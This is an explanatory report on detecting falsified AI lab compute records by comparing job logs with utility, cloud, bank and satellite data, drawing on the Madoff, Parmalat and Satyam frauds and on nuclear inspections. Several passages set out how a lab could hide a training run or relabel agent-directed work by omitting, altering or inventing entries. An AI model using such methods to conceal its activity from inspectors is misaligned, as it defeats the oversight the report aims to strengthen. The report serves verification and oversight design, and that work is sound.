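# Cross-checking independent records to detect falsified AI lab records

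## What an AI lab records and what the records must prove

Cross-checking means comparing one party's records with records of the same activity that someone else or a physical instrument produced. Auditors do this when they ask a bank to confirm a balance that a company has reported, and nuclear inspectors do it when they compare a plant's ledgers with the material they weigh. A forger can easily write one false record, but to pass the comparison they must also make every other record of the same event agree with it.

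The same method could support a law or treaty on artificial intelligence. The companies that build the largest AI systems, called labs here, increasingly use those systems to help develop the next ones, and some lawmakers want rules limiting this. Under such a rule, an inspector (whoever does the checking) would ask the lab for records of what its computers had been doing. The inspected party is the lab, together with any state behind it. The lab's staff can edit most of what it hands over, so the inspector would also want records that staff cannot easily edit at the same time, such as electricity meter readings, network traffic, cloud bills, purchases and payroll.

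Ordinary business records already exist, while many of the more ambitious methods that researchers have proposed are not ready to use. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a RAND working paper that has not had formal peer review, describes chips that log their own activity and sealed sensors that monitor them from outside, but says many of these devices have yet to be built or seriously tested. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, think that most such methods need years of research, though physical access to data centers can often substitute for them.

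### How a cluster records its work

Large AI jobs run on accelerators, chips such as GPUs (graphics processing units) that do the heavy arithmetic. A server typically holds eight accelerators. A cluster consists of hundreds or thousands of servers, connected by a fast network to one another and to shared storage. The basic unit for measuring a cluster's use is the accelerator-hour, which is one accelerator in use for one hour.

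On a cluster of this size, a researcher submits a job, which is a program plus a request for some number of accelerators, to software called the job scheduler. The scheduler queues the job, assigns it machines when enough are free, and releases them when it ends. Slurm, an open-source program, is a common scheduler. The scheduler records in the job log which account submitted the job, how many accelerators it got and on which machines, when it started and stopped, and whether it crashed. Labs keep this log to share out machines, charge projects and find broken hardware. They did not design it as evidence, and administrators sometimes correct entries for good reasons.

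A training run is the computation that sets or adjusts a model's parameters, the billions of numbers that determine how it behaves. At each step, every accelerator chip uses its share of the data to calculate how the parameters should change, then exchanges the result with the others. Something always breaks when thousands of chips work together for weeks, so the program regularly saves a checkpoint, a copy of the partly trained model from which the run can resume. One training run may therefore appear in the job log as dozens of jobs, each resuming from a checkpoint after the previous job failed.

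Inference means running a finished model to produce outputs. The job log contains little information about it, because an inference server is a single job that may run for a month. The log has one long entry whether the server answered a million requests or none. A separate request log holds the details. AI agents, which are models that run commands, read the results and decide what to do next, also use inference. An agent with the right permissions can submit jobs to the scheduler as well.

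| Record | What it contains | Who normally keeps it |
|---|---|---|
| Job log | Account, machines, start and end of each job | Infrastructure team, or the cloud company if the lab rents |
| Accelerator telemetry | Each chip's load, temperature and power draw at short intervals | Infrastructure team or cloud company |
| Run record | Settings, data and error curve of a training run | Research team |
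| Request log | Time, account and size of each inference request | Team that serves the model |
| Checkpoints | The model's parameters at successive points in training | Research team, on shared storage |
| Access records | Which people and programs hold which accounts | Security team |

Where the lab owns its machines, it employs everyone in the right-hand column. Six records in six systems can then have one author.

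A lab can use a hash to help prove that a record hasn't changed. A hash is a short fingerprint of a file, computed from its contents with a public formula. SHA-256, which is widely used, turns a file of any size into 64 characters. Changing one digit anywhere in the file produces a completely different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to construct a second file with the same hash. If a lab gives an inspector the hash of its job log in March, the inspector can confirm in June that the log hasn't changed, without having kept a copy. The hash doesn't show that the log was accurate in March, because a false log can be hashed too.

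### The example site

The worked examples use a hypothetical data center with 10,000 accelerators, inspected over a 90-day period, for a total capacity of 21.6 million accelerator-hours. The job log shows the accelerators busy for 60% of that time, or 12.96 million accelerator-hours, and idle for the remaining 8.64 million. That much idle time is not suspicious in itself, because machines fail, maintenance takes them out of service, and some accelerators sit unused while large jobs wait for enough of them to be free.

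Unknown to the inspectors, the lab also used 2,000 of the accelerators for 45 days on a training run that it left out of the log. That is 2.16 million accelerator-hours. If each chip sustains 4×10^14 operations a second, roughly what an Nvidia H100 (an accelerator from 2022) manages in training at 40% of its peak speed, the run comes to

2,000 chips × 45 days × 86,400 seconds × 4×10^14 ≈ 3×10^24 operations,

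or about ten times the computing that went into OpenAI's GPT-3 in 2020. The site was really busy 70% of the time. The hidden run took up a quarter of the hours that the log shows as idle, so there was room in that supposedly idle time for four such runs, and an inspector who had only the job log could not exclude any of them.

The size, 2,000 chips for a month and a half, is deliberately awkward because it falls at or just under the lower edge of the range that Baker and colleagues' methods cover. They restrict those methods to "large-scale" computing, meaning thousands of high-end chips over multiple months, and expect that much smaller uses could go undetected within the margins of error of physical sensors.

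### Amount, kind and direction

A rule on automated research may need the records to show how much computing the site did, what kind of job each part of it was, and whether people or AI systems directed the work. Cross-checking is much better at verifying the amount of computing than at verifying who or what directed the work.

Computing leaves physical traces that are hard to avoid. An accelerator at work draws power, gives off heat, costs somebody money and is unavailable for anything else, so several outsiders end up measuring something that rises and falls with the amount of computing. Accelerator hours can also be added together, which makes it possible to check that declared uses sum to all the computing a site performed. This check is called compute accounting. Baker and colleagues prefer to count computing over other inputs because electricity has too many other uses, while data and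 algorithms take up hardly any physical space.

Whether a job is training or inference is harder to establish. Training usually moves far more data between accelerators than inference does, and it writes large checkpoints. But an inspected party can spend resources to blur the difference, and Scher and Thiergart doubt that power readings alone could classify jobs reliably when a well-resourced state is trying to mislead inspectors. They are more hopeful if inspectors get temporary access to the code. Training and inference also overlap when no one is trying to deceive. In reinforcement learning, a common training method, a model makes many attempts at a task, which is inference, and the program then adjusts the model's parameters according to how well the attempts went, which is training.

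It is hard to verify whether a person or an AI agent directed the work. A job that runs on 64 accelerators for a day has the same power draw, network traffic, checkpoints and cost whether a researcher or an agent issued the command that launched it. The differences are in the account name in the log, the transcript of the agent's own inference and perhaps a note that somebody approved the job. All of these are administratively editable records, meaning that a person with the right account can change them. It is also hard to define who directed the work. If a researcher approves a plan in one line and an agent then runs two hundred experiments, reasonable people will disagree about who was in charge, and physical measurements can't resolve that disagreement.

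A limit on automated research is mostly a rule about how research is directed, which is hard to check from the amount of computing alone. But that amount still limits how much automated research a lab can do, because agents and most of their experiments need accelerators. If inspectors can account for nearly every accelerator hour at a site, the lab can do little undeclared automated research there. To check the hours it has declared, inspectors would probably have to rely on people. Baker and colleagues count interviews and whistleblower programs among the methods that need the least preparation, but call their effectiveness unclear because it depends on how many staff know the secret and how loyal they are.

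### Leaving out, altering and inventing

Baker and colleagues divide the inspector's task into two checks. Inspectors have to confirm that declared uses of computing, meaning those the inspected party has reported, comply with the rules, and they have to rule out undeclared uses. If both checks succeed, all the large-scale computing complied.

Inspectors have to look for four kinds of violation: false declarations, honest declarations of something the rules forbid, undeclared computing on clusters they know about, and undeclared computing on clusters they don't. RAND's scheme calls for extensive declarations, covering model parameters, training and usage data, training code, intermediate results and figures on how heavily the hardware was used, all passing through technology that keeps them confidential. The scheme is only about as strong as its weakest part, since a lab with something to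 hide will choose the route where inspectors are least likely to catch it.

Three kinds of falsification follow from this, and each leaves a different sign.

At the example site, the lab hides a run by leaving it out of the job log, so its 2,000 machines appear idle. Inspectors would catch this by finding more power use or traffic than the logged jobs can explain.

An altered entry lists the correct hours and machines for a job but describes the job falsely. It might label a forbidden training run as customer inference, or give a person's name in place of an agent's account. Comparing totals won't reveal the change, because the totals are correct. Inspectors have to look at what the job produced and who could have used it.

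Inventing an entry means logging a job that never ran. If the machine was idle, this creates a deficit, because no electricity was used for the logged job. Invented entries are more serious when they hide a real run by attributing its hours and power to a fictitious job that is permitted. The logged amounts then match the amounts used, so the remaining check is whether the fictitious job had any inputs, outputs, customers or staff.

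Reconciliation means comparing two records of the same activity and explaining every difference between them. An unexplained difference is a mismatch. Most mismatches will have ordinary causes, such as clocks that are out of sync or a meter that also serves the office next door. Reconciling records at a known site will not reveal a second site that inspectors don't know about, except perhaps through the lab's purchases for it.

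### The law in December 2026

No law or agreement in force in early December 2026 appears to give inspectors a standing right to enter a lab, examine its computing records and compare them with outside sources. Regulators can, however, demand documents when they investigate a particular suspicion.

The European Union comes closest with its AI Act of 2024, which lets the European Commission require the maker of a general-purpose model to hand over documentation. The Commission can also evaluate the model, with access that may extend to source code. Its enforcement powers took effect in August 2026 under the Act's timetable. The documentation must include the amount of computing used in training and the known or estimated energy consumption, which an inspector could check against each other. But the company supplies both figures, and the Act does not set up inspections of job logs. The Act's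 strictest duties are presumed to apply to models trained with more than 10^25 operations, over three times as many as the example site's hidden run used.

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, has a higher threshold still, 10^26 operations, but it also counts the computing used for any earlier model that a developer builds on. The law lets companies design their own risk management, requires them to disclose evidence for it, and empowers government bodies to verify their claims, according to *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report with Scott Singer as lead writer. It has inspired similar laws in New York and Illinois, and Illinois also requires safety audits, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026). A safety audit might touch on a lab's computing records, but that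 is far from a right to compare its job logs with a utility's meter readings.

The United States has only voluntary arrangements at the federal level. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives of six technology companies signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies promise internal controls, an internal team to check them, an independent outside auditor to assess whether the controls work, and a board committee to oversee the rest. Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the accord creates no government-appointed auditor, so the companies choose their own, and that it prescribes no single testing method.

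The dialogue between the United States and China has covered verification less. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reported that, ahead of the November summit in Shenzhen, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent expected the two sides to exchange good practice on testing models before release and to set up a direct channel to warn each other of serious incidents. Afterwards he said that Trump and Xi Jinping had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Neither article mentions inspections or any other way for one side to check the other's conduct.

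Bills in Congress would go further. MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* describes one that would require developers to give the National Security Agency access to powerful models, and to information about their training, before release or deployment. That bill would presumably not cover a research run that never led to a release or deployment. The FRONTIER Act, before the House since July, would require independent audits of the largest developers. Germer (2026), in *The accounting lesson Congress still hasn't applied to AI*, welcomed the bill but objected that oversight begins too late without records made at the time and truly independent verification.

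According to a Politico report summarized in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), Representative Lori Trahan, who co-wrote the bill, was reworking it in November to cover recursive self-improvement, meaning the use of AI to develop its own successors while people do little of the work. Developers would have to disclose such work and have it audited. Her Republican co-author had not signed on to the changes. Of these measures, only the revised bill would directly target automated research. Its usefulness would depend largely on whether auditors could get records directly from the utility and the cloud company or had to rely on what the lab gave them.

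## Getting records directly from outsiders: lessons from accounting fraud

Auditors learned from a series of frauds that a record obtained directly from an outsider is much stronger evidence than a copy supplied by the company under audit. Several of the largest frauds of recent decades went undetected for years while relying on forged documents that agreed with one another. In each case, a bank or clearing house held a genuine record that contradicted the forgery, but the people checking either never asked for it or let the company relay the request and the reply.

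### Madoff's special programs

Bernard Madoff ran a genuine brokerage in New York alongside an investment business that was a Ponzi scheme, in which he paid departing clients with other clients' deposits. He told most clients that he was buying shares in large American companies and hedging them with options. He made almost none of these trades, so his staff had to invent every document that described them.

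Two programmers, Jerome O'Hara and George Perez, wrote the software for this. An FBI agent described it in a criminal complaint sworn in November 2009, the U.S. Department of Justice's *United States of America v. Jerome O'Hara, and George Perez*. According to the agent, the brokerage and the investment business used separate servers. The brokerage's server received data from the trading system and from the Depository Trust Company (DTC), which holds securities for US banks and brokers and records who owns them. Staff regularly used it to print "break sheets", which listed every difference between the firm's figures and DTC's. The investment business's server received no outside data, although the programmers could have connected it to DTC. Staff typed in trades chosen with hindsight from published share prices, and the server turned them into statements for thousands of clients.

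That contrast suggests an easy test, which is to ask a lab for its history of small discrepancies with outsiders' records. A business that really trades, or really runs a data center, accumulates such a history because mistakes cost it money, so it regularly compares its records with outsiders'. If a lab has never disputed an electricity bill or corrected its job log against a cloud invoice, it may just be careless, but the inspector should find out why.

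The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US securities markets, and a European accounting firm reviewed the business at least five times between 2004 and 2008. For these reviews, the agent alleged, O'Hara and Perez wrote "special" programs that turned the trades already reported to clients into more detailed records. These covered fewer than about 20 of the thousands of clients, so that the business would look small. Madoff wanted plenty of realistic detail with no odd patterns, so the programs cut each share trade into as many as 15 pieces and gave each piece a random execution time and trading partner. Other programs worked backwards from the invented execution times to produce the times at which clients' orders had supposedly arrived.

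The programs listed different trading partners for different reviewers. They drew on a list of about 65 European firms for the SEC and on American firms for the European accountants, because Madoff expected each reviewer to have trouble getting information from across the Atlantic. The reviewers could have exposed this by comparing their copies, since the same trades had different partners in each. A client could also have exposed the fraud, because the statements mailed to clients showed large holdings, while those prepared for the SEC showed no securities in the accounts.

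The agent also alleged that O'Hara forged DTC's own reports. One program took a genuine month-end DTC file for the brokerage, added the clients' fictitious shares and printed the result in DTC's layout. Madoff's staff showed such reports to the European accountants in 2005. The false DTC reports agreed with the false trade records because both came from the same invented trades, so comparing them could not reveal the fraud. DTC's own file still had the true holdings, and nobody at Madoff's firm could edit it.

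In April 2006, according to the complaint, one or both programmers tried to delete 218 of the 225 special programs. The SEC (2009) alleged in parallel civil charges that they left the monthly backup tapes alone, and the FBI later used those tapes, among other sources, to read the programs. The two men cashed out their accounts and told Madoff that they would no longer lie for him. Madoff arranged for them to be offered more money, and each accepted a raise of about 25% and a bonus of more than $60,000.

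### What the trial established

The complaint had to show only probable cause, far less than proof. In March 2014, after a trial of more than five months, a jury convicted O'Hara, Perez and three other employees on all 31 counts. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Five Former Employees Of Bernard L. Madoff Investment Securities Found Guilty* (2014) summarizes the evidence, including the records for a small subset of clients, the changed account names, the random algorithms behind share numbers and execution times, the invented order times and the statements in a special format. It doesn't mention the forged DTC reports or the figure of 218 out of 225, so those two details are best treated as allegations.

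The Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit upheld all five convictions in April 2016 (Fortune, 2016). In *United States v. Bonventre*, the court wrote that the two programmers, O'Hara and Perez, had filled books and records with randomly generated numbers to deceive regulators and clients. It also counted the deletion of special programs from the server as evidence of guilty intent. O'Hara and Perez had each received two and a half years in prison, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Four Employees Of Bernard L. Madoff's Fraudulent Investment Advisory Business Sentenced* (2014).

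Prosecutors said the trial had traced Madoff's fraud back to at least the early 1970s, while the 2009 complaint went back only to the 1980s. By either account, it ran for more than 20 years. It ended in December 2008 because clients, frightened by the financial crisis, asked for more money than Madoff had left, and he confessed.

### The questions the SEC did not ask

The SEC had many chances to stop Madoff's scheme sooner. Kotz (2009), the agency's Inspector General, presented the findings of his investigation to the Senate Banking Committee in *Written Testimony of H. David Kotz*. The SEC received six substantive complaints about Madoff between 1992 and 2008. It carried out three examinations and two investigations of his investment business but never verified his trading with an independent third party.

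According to the SEC staff's report, the purpose of its 1992 examination was to check that certain clients' securities were in Madoff's accounts at DTC. The examiners looked at DTC records, but they got them from Madoff. Kotz thought there was an "excellent chance" that requesting the records from DTC itself would have uncovered the fraud 16 years before it collapsed.

In December 2003 another team drafted a letter asking the National Association of Securities Dealers (NASD), then the brokers' own regulator, for independent data on Madoff's trades. The team never sent it, saying the data would take too long to review. In 2005 a third team did write to an outsider. Madoff had told them that Barclays cleared trades for his brokers in London, so they asked Barclays for all trading by two of his largest client funds and by any account he controlled. Barclays replied that he had recently opened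 an account and that it had seen no recent transactions in it. It added that a British affiliate had a trading relationship with a Madoff company. The official who received the reply decided it needed no follow-up, and nobody contacted the affiliate. His examiners said he had not shared the reply with them.

Later, enforcement staff asked the NASD whether Madoff held any options on a particular date. The NASD replied that he held none, although options were central to the strategy he claimed to use, and the staff did not follow up. They also drafted a letter to his supposed European trading partners but decided not to send it.

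These lapses had ordinary causes, including inexperience, competing work and a narrow focus on a different offense. The SEC Office of Inspector General's *Review and Analysis of OCIE Examinations of Bernard L. Madoff Investment Securities* (2009), a follow-up audit of the SEC's examinations office (OCIE), describes another cause. Examiners in 2005 wanted to visit the funds that invested with Madoff, but their supervisor refused, apparently in part because he feared a lawsuit if the funds then withdrew their money. An inspector at an AI lab could have the same worry, since questioning a bank or cloud provider might damage a company that turns out to be innocent. The usual remedy is to make such questions routine, so that asking them doesn't suggest the company is under suspicion.

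For the same audit, consultants made the request that the 2003 team had drafted, but for a few days in March 2005. They compared the NASD's data with the statements of one fund manager that invested through Madoff. For every stock and day they checked, the statements showed two to 12 times as much trading as Madoff's firm had reported for its entire business. The discrepancy with DTC's records was even larger. On 26 January 2005, DTC held 90,200 shares of 14 large companies for Madoff's firm, while his confirmations to a single client showed 35,682,300 shares of the same 14, almost 400 times as many. Errors in timing or bookkeeping could not plausibly explain a gap that large.

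The consultants had the advantage of knowing what they were looking for, and they could not check everything. Their options data were incomplete, and Treasury bills can be held at foreign institutions that don't have to answer the SEC. But one request about shares would have been enough to raise serious questions. Benefits Canada reported that Madoff had given investigators his DTC account number, and according to the ABA Journal, the SEC's failure to check astonished him.

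The failed examinations also did harm, because Madoff cited them to hesitant investors as proof that he was honest. Inspections of AI labs could do similar harm if inspectors certify compliance from records the lab supplied.

### Parmalat, Satyam and Peregrine

Most company frauds need less programming than Madoff's did. When an auditor asks a bank to confirm a balance, the forger only has to intercept the exchange and fake the bank's reply.

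Parmalat, an Italian dairy group, claimed that a subsidiary in the Cayman Islands had €3.95 billion at Bank of America in New York. The subsidiary's auditors, Grant Thornton, had a letter confirming the balance, but it was forged. By most accounts the auditors had sent their request through Parmalat's own mail, which let its staff intercept it and forge the reply. Parmalat had been hiding losses for more than a decade by December 2003, when it ran short of cash and Bank of America announced that the account did not exist. If the auditors had mailed the request themselves and had the bank reply directly to their office, they would have learned this much earlier.

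Satyam, an Indian software company, reported more than $1 billion in cash that it did not have. Its chairman, Ramalinga Raju, confessed in January 2009, after shareholders blocked a plan to fill the gap by buying two companies linked to his family. The SEC, which had jurisdiction because Satyam's shares traded in New York, dated the fraud from at least 2003 to 2008. In 2011 it found that the Indian affiliates of PricewaterhouseCoopers had let Satyam's management send and receive all bank confirmations. The auditors accepted the bank documents that Satyam's staff handed them. They would have exposed the missing money if they had sent requests directly to the bank branches and received the replies directly.

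Russell Wasendorf, the founder of the Iowa futures broker Peregrine Financial Group, forged bank statements for nearly 20 years and took more than $200 million of customers' money. His regulators wrote to the bank, but they used the address on the forged statements, which was a post office box he rented. He filled in the confirmation forms himself, forged a bank officer's signature and mailed them back. The regulators could have exposed the fraud at any point by looking up the bank's address elsewhere or phoning its main switchboard. In July 2012 his regulator began using an electronic system to get confirmations directly from the bank. Wasendorf attempted suicide and left a written confession.

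### The procedure and the auditing standards

Direct confirmation means getting a record from the outside body that holds it, by a channel that the inspected party does not control. Each of the four frauds got past a missing or badly handled step in it:

1. The inspector chooses whom to ask. Madoff chose trading partners for each reviewer according to how hard they would be to reach.
2. The inspector finds the address independently, from a public register or an earlier contact, and never from the document under test. This is where Peregrine's regulators failed.
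3. The inspector sends the request without passing it through the inspected party's mail room, email system or staff.
4. The reply comes straight to the inspector, who checks that it came from the right organization. At Satyam the auditors gave up both the sending and the receiving.
5. Somebody reads the reply and pursues anything unexpected, including a reply of "no activity".

Current auditing standards require much the same. International Standard on Auditing 505 requires auditors who use confirmations to control the process, including choosing the right party to ask, addressing requests properly and having replies sent directly to them. Its guidance suggests testing some or all of the addresses before sending the requests. If management refuses to let auditors write to someone, they must ask why, consider how the refusal affects their assessment of fraud risk, and look for the evidence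 another way. They must also investigate replies that disagree with the company's figures.

For companies listed in the United States, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board adopted a new confirmation standard, AS 2310, in 2023. It applies to financial years ending on or after 15 June 2025 and requires auditors to confirm cash held by third parties or check it directly in the outside body's own records. The auditor, not the company's internal audit staff, must choose the items, send the requests and receive the replies. If the messages go through an electronic service, the auditor must consider whether its controls would stop anyone from intercepting or altering them, and whether the company could override those controls.

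A confirmation request can state a figure and ask whether the outsider agrees, or leave a blank for the outsider to fill in. Blank requests get fewer replies, but they prevent a clerk from agreeing to a figure without checking it. They suit an inspector better because they also don't reveal the lab's claim to the outsider.

The international standard mainly governs how auditors confirm records with outsiders, and leaves them much discretion over whether to do so. A rule for AI labs should probably allow less discretion, at least for electricity and rented computing. Kotz's office drew a similar lesson from the Madoff case. It recommended that examiners verify a sample of trades or balances with independent parties whenever someone specifically alleges fraud, and the SEC's examinations office agreed.

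### Whom to ask about an AI lab

No single outsider plays the part of DTC for computing. Several outsiders each hold part of the picture.

| Outsider | What it holds | What to ask for |
|---|---|---|
| Electricity utility | Meter readings at short intervals, bills, the size of the connection | Readings from every meter at the site, any meter changed or repaired, and other supply points in the lab's name |
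| Cloud provider | Usage and charges by account and machine type | Accelerator-hours per day for every account the lab or its affiliates use, including closed accounts and purchases through resellers |
| Network carrier | Capacity and traffic volume of each connection | A list of all connections to the site and the volume each way over time, without the contents |
| Chip supplier | Orders, serial numbers, delivery addresses, warranty replacements | Every accelerator delivered to the lab or on its behalf, and where it went |
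| Bank | Accounts and payments | All accounts in the lab's name, and payments to power, cloud, network and hardware companies |

The requests cover everything the outsider holds on the lab, because confirming only the accounts that the lab names would miss undeclared ones. At Parmalat, a confirmation could test whether a declared account existed, but an inspector looking for hidden computing has the harder job of finding undeclared accounts. Replies can help, since a bank's list of payments may include a cloud provider that the lab never mentioned.

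Which outsider matters most depends on where the computing took place. At the example site the lab owns its machines, so no cloud provider has a record of the hidden run, and the chip supplier can confirm only that the lab has 10,000 accelerators. The utility is most likely to have a useful record. If its meter records every 15 minutes, the 90-day inspection period gives 8,640 readings per meter. The inspector should get these from the utility rather than from a spreadsheet or printed bills at the lab. If the lab had rented the 2,000 accelerators instead, the provider's billing system would show about 2.16 million accelerator-hours that the lab had not declared.

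Outsiders' records, like physical measurements, are much better evidence of how much computing was done than of what it was for or who directed it. A cloud provider may know which account started a machine, but the lab decides who uses that account.

Outsiders also owe their customers confidentiality, so financial auditors get the client's written permission before asking for records. An agreement on AI could require each lab to sign standing permissions for its utilities, cloud providers, carriers, suppliers and banks before the first inspection. Inspectors could then send requests without telling the lab when or why, and the lab would have no chance to object to a particular one. Inspectors could also learn what normal replies look like by sending small, unannounced requests in ordinary months.

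Getting records directly from outsiders doesn't help if the outsiders are part of the deception. Before the German payments company Wirecard collapsed in 2020, its auditors received false confirmations from a supposed trustee. A state that wanted to protect its leading lab might be able to instruct the utility, the carrier and the bank all to falsify their records.

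## Choosing records that are hard to alter and separately controlled

A record from an outsider is strong evidence only if the outsider is free to contradict the lab. Before relying on any record, an inspector should ask who could change it after the event and who could order them to. For example, a database administrator may be the only person able to edit the job log, but her managers could tell her to do it.

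Records often meet one of these criteria but not the other. A cloud provider could edit its billing database in seconds, but the lab cannot order it to. A handwritten logbook at the lab would be tedious to rewrite, but everyone who could do so works for the lab. The DTC file that contradicted Madoff's statements was an ordinary computer file, but his firm could not change it. If no record meets both criteria, the inspector should at least choose records with different weaknesses, so that a forger needs more than one kind of help.

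A physically anchored record comes from a physical process that its keeper cannot undo, such as a training run's use of metered electricity. An administratively editable record, such as a job log entry, lacks this protection.

A physical measurement becomes easy to alter once it is stored as data. For example, software may collect a building's electricity meter count every 15 minutes and store it in a database, from which a clerk exports it to a spreadsheet. From the database onward, the figure is about as easy to change as the job log. Inspectors should therefore take readings as close to the physical process as they can. Most electricity meters display the total energy used since installation, so an inspector who reads the display on the first and last days of the inspection period can check the difference against the sum of the stored readings. Solid-state drives keep a similar total of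 the data written to them.

### Ranking a data center's records

The table ranks nine records by how hard it would be for a lab to alter them without outside help, starting with the hardest.

| Record | Who can alter it | Trace that an alteration leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Satellite images | The image company; the lab can change only what is visible on the ground | Older images, or those of a competing company, show something different |
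| Utility meter | The utility's metering staff, or someone who tampers with the meter | Broken seals, repair records, disagreement with the utility's meters further up the line |
| Carrier traffic data | The network carrier's staff | Disagreement with equipment at the other end of the connection |
| Invoices, as held by the issuer | The issuer's accounts staff | Disagreement with bank payments and the issuer's reported revenue |
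| Drive wear counters | The manufacturer, or a technician with its tools; the lab can also replace drives | Wear that does not fit a drive's age, unfamiliar serial numbers |
| Backups | Whoever runs the backup system, often the lab's own staff | Changed hashes, missing copies, differences from the live system |
| Rack meter | The lab's building staff | Rack totals that no longer fit the utility's total |
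| Chip telemetry | The lab's infrastructure staff | Gaps, or loads that the rack meter contradicts |
| Job log | The scheduler's administrators | Missing job numbers, differences from backups |

A backup that another company holds under its own accounts should rank near the top, and an invoice printed out by the lab should rank near the bottom. The order of the records in between depends on local arrangements.

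The ranking also doesn't measure how informative a record is, and the records at the top are often the least informative. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* compared images with company announcements for two sites, Khazna's data center in Ajman in the United Arab Emirates and xAI's Colossus in Memphis. The images contradicted parts of the official accounts. Satellite images can show buildings, substations, rows of backup generators and cooling equipment, but not the chips indoors. The study concentrated on sites of at least 50 to 100 megawatts. The example site would draw perhaps 15 megawatts, and its hidden run would have changed almost nothing that a satellite could see. Images would be more useful for finding an undeclared second building.

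The job log, at the bottom of the list, is the only one of the nine records that normally names the account behind each job. Inspectors need it, but they can use the records that are harder to alter to limit how much a lab could hide by falsifying it.

### North Korea's plutonium

Nuclear inspectors have used physical evidence to check the claims of states that had strong reasons to mislead them. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that states are not diverting nuclear material to weapons. In May 1992 North Korea sent the agency its first declaration of the material it held. According to an account published by the United Nations, North Korea showed inspectors less than 100 grams of plutonium and said that this was all it had separated, in a single operation in 1990. *North Korean Plutonium Production* (Albright, 1994) points out that this amount is too small for even a crude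 bomb.

Plutonium forms in the fuel of a working reactor. To extract it, a plant dissolves the used fuel and separates the plutonium from the liquid waste. The mix of plutonium isotopes (forms of the element with different weights) depends on how long the fuel spent in the reactor, and the plutonium and waste from one batch of fuel should share a history. North Korea could write anything in its operating records, but the plutonium and the waste still existed, and inspectors sampled both.

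In July 1992, the results began to conflict with North Korea's declaration, according to the IAEA's *Report by the Director General of the International Atomic Energy Agency* (1993). The plutonium did not fit the declared history of the fuel. The plutonium and the waste also did not fit each other or the claim of a single operation, and Hans Blix, the agency's head, compared them to two gloves that didn't match.

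Former inspectors recalled that remark in PNNL's *The Path towards Strengthened Safeguards*, a series of recorded conversations from an American government laboratory. They also recalled that North Korea had voluntarily accepted some of the sampling because its officials did not know how much the newest laboratory methods could reveal. Inspectors of AI labs should not expect this advantage, since a lab's engineers know what an electricity meter records.

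The samples discredited the declaration but did not establish the true amount of plutonium. The IAEA told North Korea that it could not rule out additional plutonium, "grams or kilograms". To find out more, it asked to examine two sites that it believed held nuclear waste. North Korea refused, saying that the sites were military and that the agency had used information from a third party. Inspectors then showed the agency's governing board satellite images of a waste area before and after someone had covered it with earth, grass and trees. On 1 April 1993 the board found North Korea in breach of its agreement.

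Physical evidence also needs guarding. In 1998 the GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, reported that North Korea still would not let the IAEA monitor its liquid waste tanks, although removing or altering the waste could destroy evidence of what the plant had done. According to the IAEA's *Report by the Director General* (2002), the agency still could not verify North Korea's declaration ten years after it was made. An inspected party could likewise alter a meter or drive that it keeps between inspections.

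### South Africa's enrichment records

In South Africa, the inspectors relied more on paperwork. The country signed a safeguards agreement with the IAEA in September 1991, after years of enriching uranium without full inspections. The agency had to establish whether South Africa's declared stock was everything its plants had made.

Enrichment raises the proportion of uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction, and leaves depleted uranium behind. Any uranium-235 that enters a plant must either come out or still be inside it, so inspectors can compare the amount going in with the amounts in the product and the depleted uranium. When they did this for South Africa's pilot plant, the amounts did not match. The IAEA thought the depleted uranium might explain the difference, because the plant's managers had considered it nearly worthless and had not measured it carefully.

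The inspectors also checked the declared output against records of how the plant had operated. According to the IAEA's *South Africa's Nuclear Capabilities* (1992), these covered transfers between facilities, electricity consumption, which parts of the plant were running, operating settings, and what went in and came out. The records agreed with one another and with the declared output over 15 years.

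The comparison therefore included electricity use, but this was a weak check. The figures came with the operating records that the state's Atomic Energy Corporation handed over, and the IAEA's account mentions none from the electricity utility. The plant began making highly enriched uranium in January 1978 and stopped in August 1979 for almost two years, so the electricity figures, which started in 1980, missed its entire first production run. By the second half of 1979, according to the IAEA's *The Denuclearization of Africa* (1993), the plant had made enough for South Africa's first nuclear device.

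One inspector used a method that would suit an AI lab. He reconstructed the plant's operating history from the records, estimated the losses, and calculated how much 90% enriched uranium it could reasonably have produced. He said in the PNNL conversations that he did not know the declared amount until he had given his own figure. Estimating losses involves many small judgments, and knowing the declared amount might have biased them toward it. At the example site, an inspector could likewise estimate the accelerator-hours from the utility's data before opening the job log.

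By September 1993, after four more visits and a detailed re-examination of the records, the team had greatly reduced the discrepancy. The team concluded that the declared amounts were consistent with what the pilot plant could have produced.

The inspectors could do this only because South Africa had kept 15 years of records when the rules required five. One inspector recalled in the PNNL conversations that, to test whether the records were genuine, the FBI and agencies from other countries dated samples of the paper and ink, and all reached the same result. His colleague had never doubted the records, because he had come to recognize the habits of the people who wrote them. The dating test is better evidence than his impression, but neither would be much use with a database, because a job log typed this morning can look exactly like one from last year.

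The checks supported the amount of uranium South Africa had declared, but the country was still concealing what the uranium had been for. In 1992 the team visited Vastrap, a military site in the Kalahari Desert, and reported no evidence that anyone had used it to test nuclear explosives. South Africa had dug two test shafts there in the 1970s but never used them for a test. In February 1993, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Said to Consider Plan to Buy S. Africa Uranium*, the director of the CIA expressed concern about the accuracy of the declaration. The next month South Africa's president announced that the country had built nuclear weapons and then dismantled them. One of the inspectors later said that the truth would have come out anyway, because South Africa had far more highly enriched uranium than its research reactor needed. An inspector at an AI lab could similarly ask what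 a large amount of computing was for if it had no obvious customer or product.

### Wirecard and common control

If one party controls several sources that look separate, it can dictate what they all contain. The false confirmations from Wirecard's supposed trustee show how convincing such sources can be.

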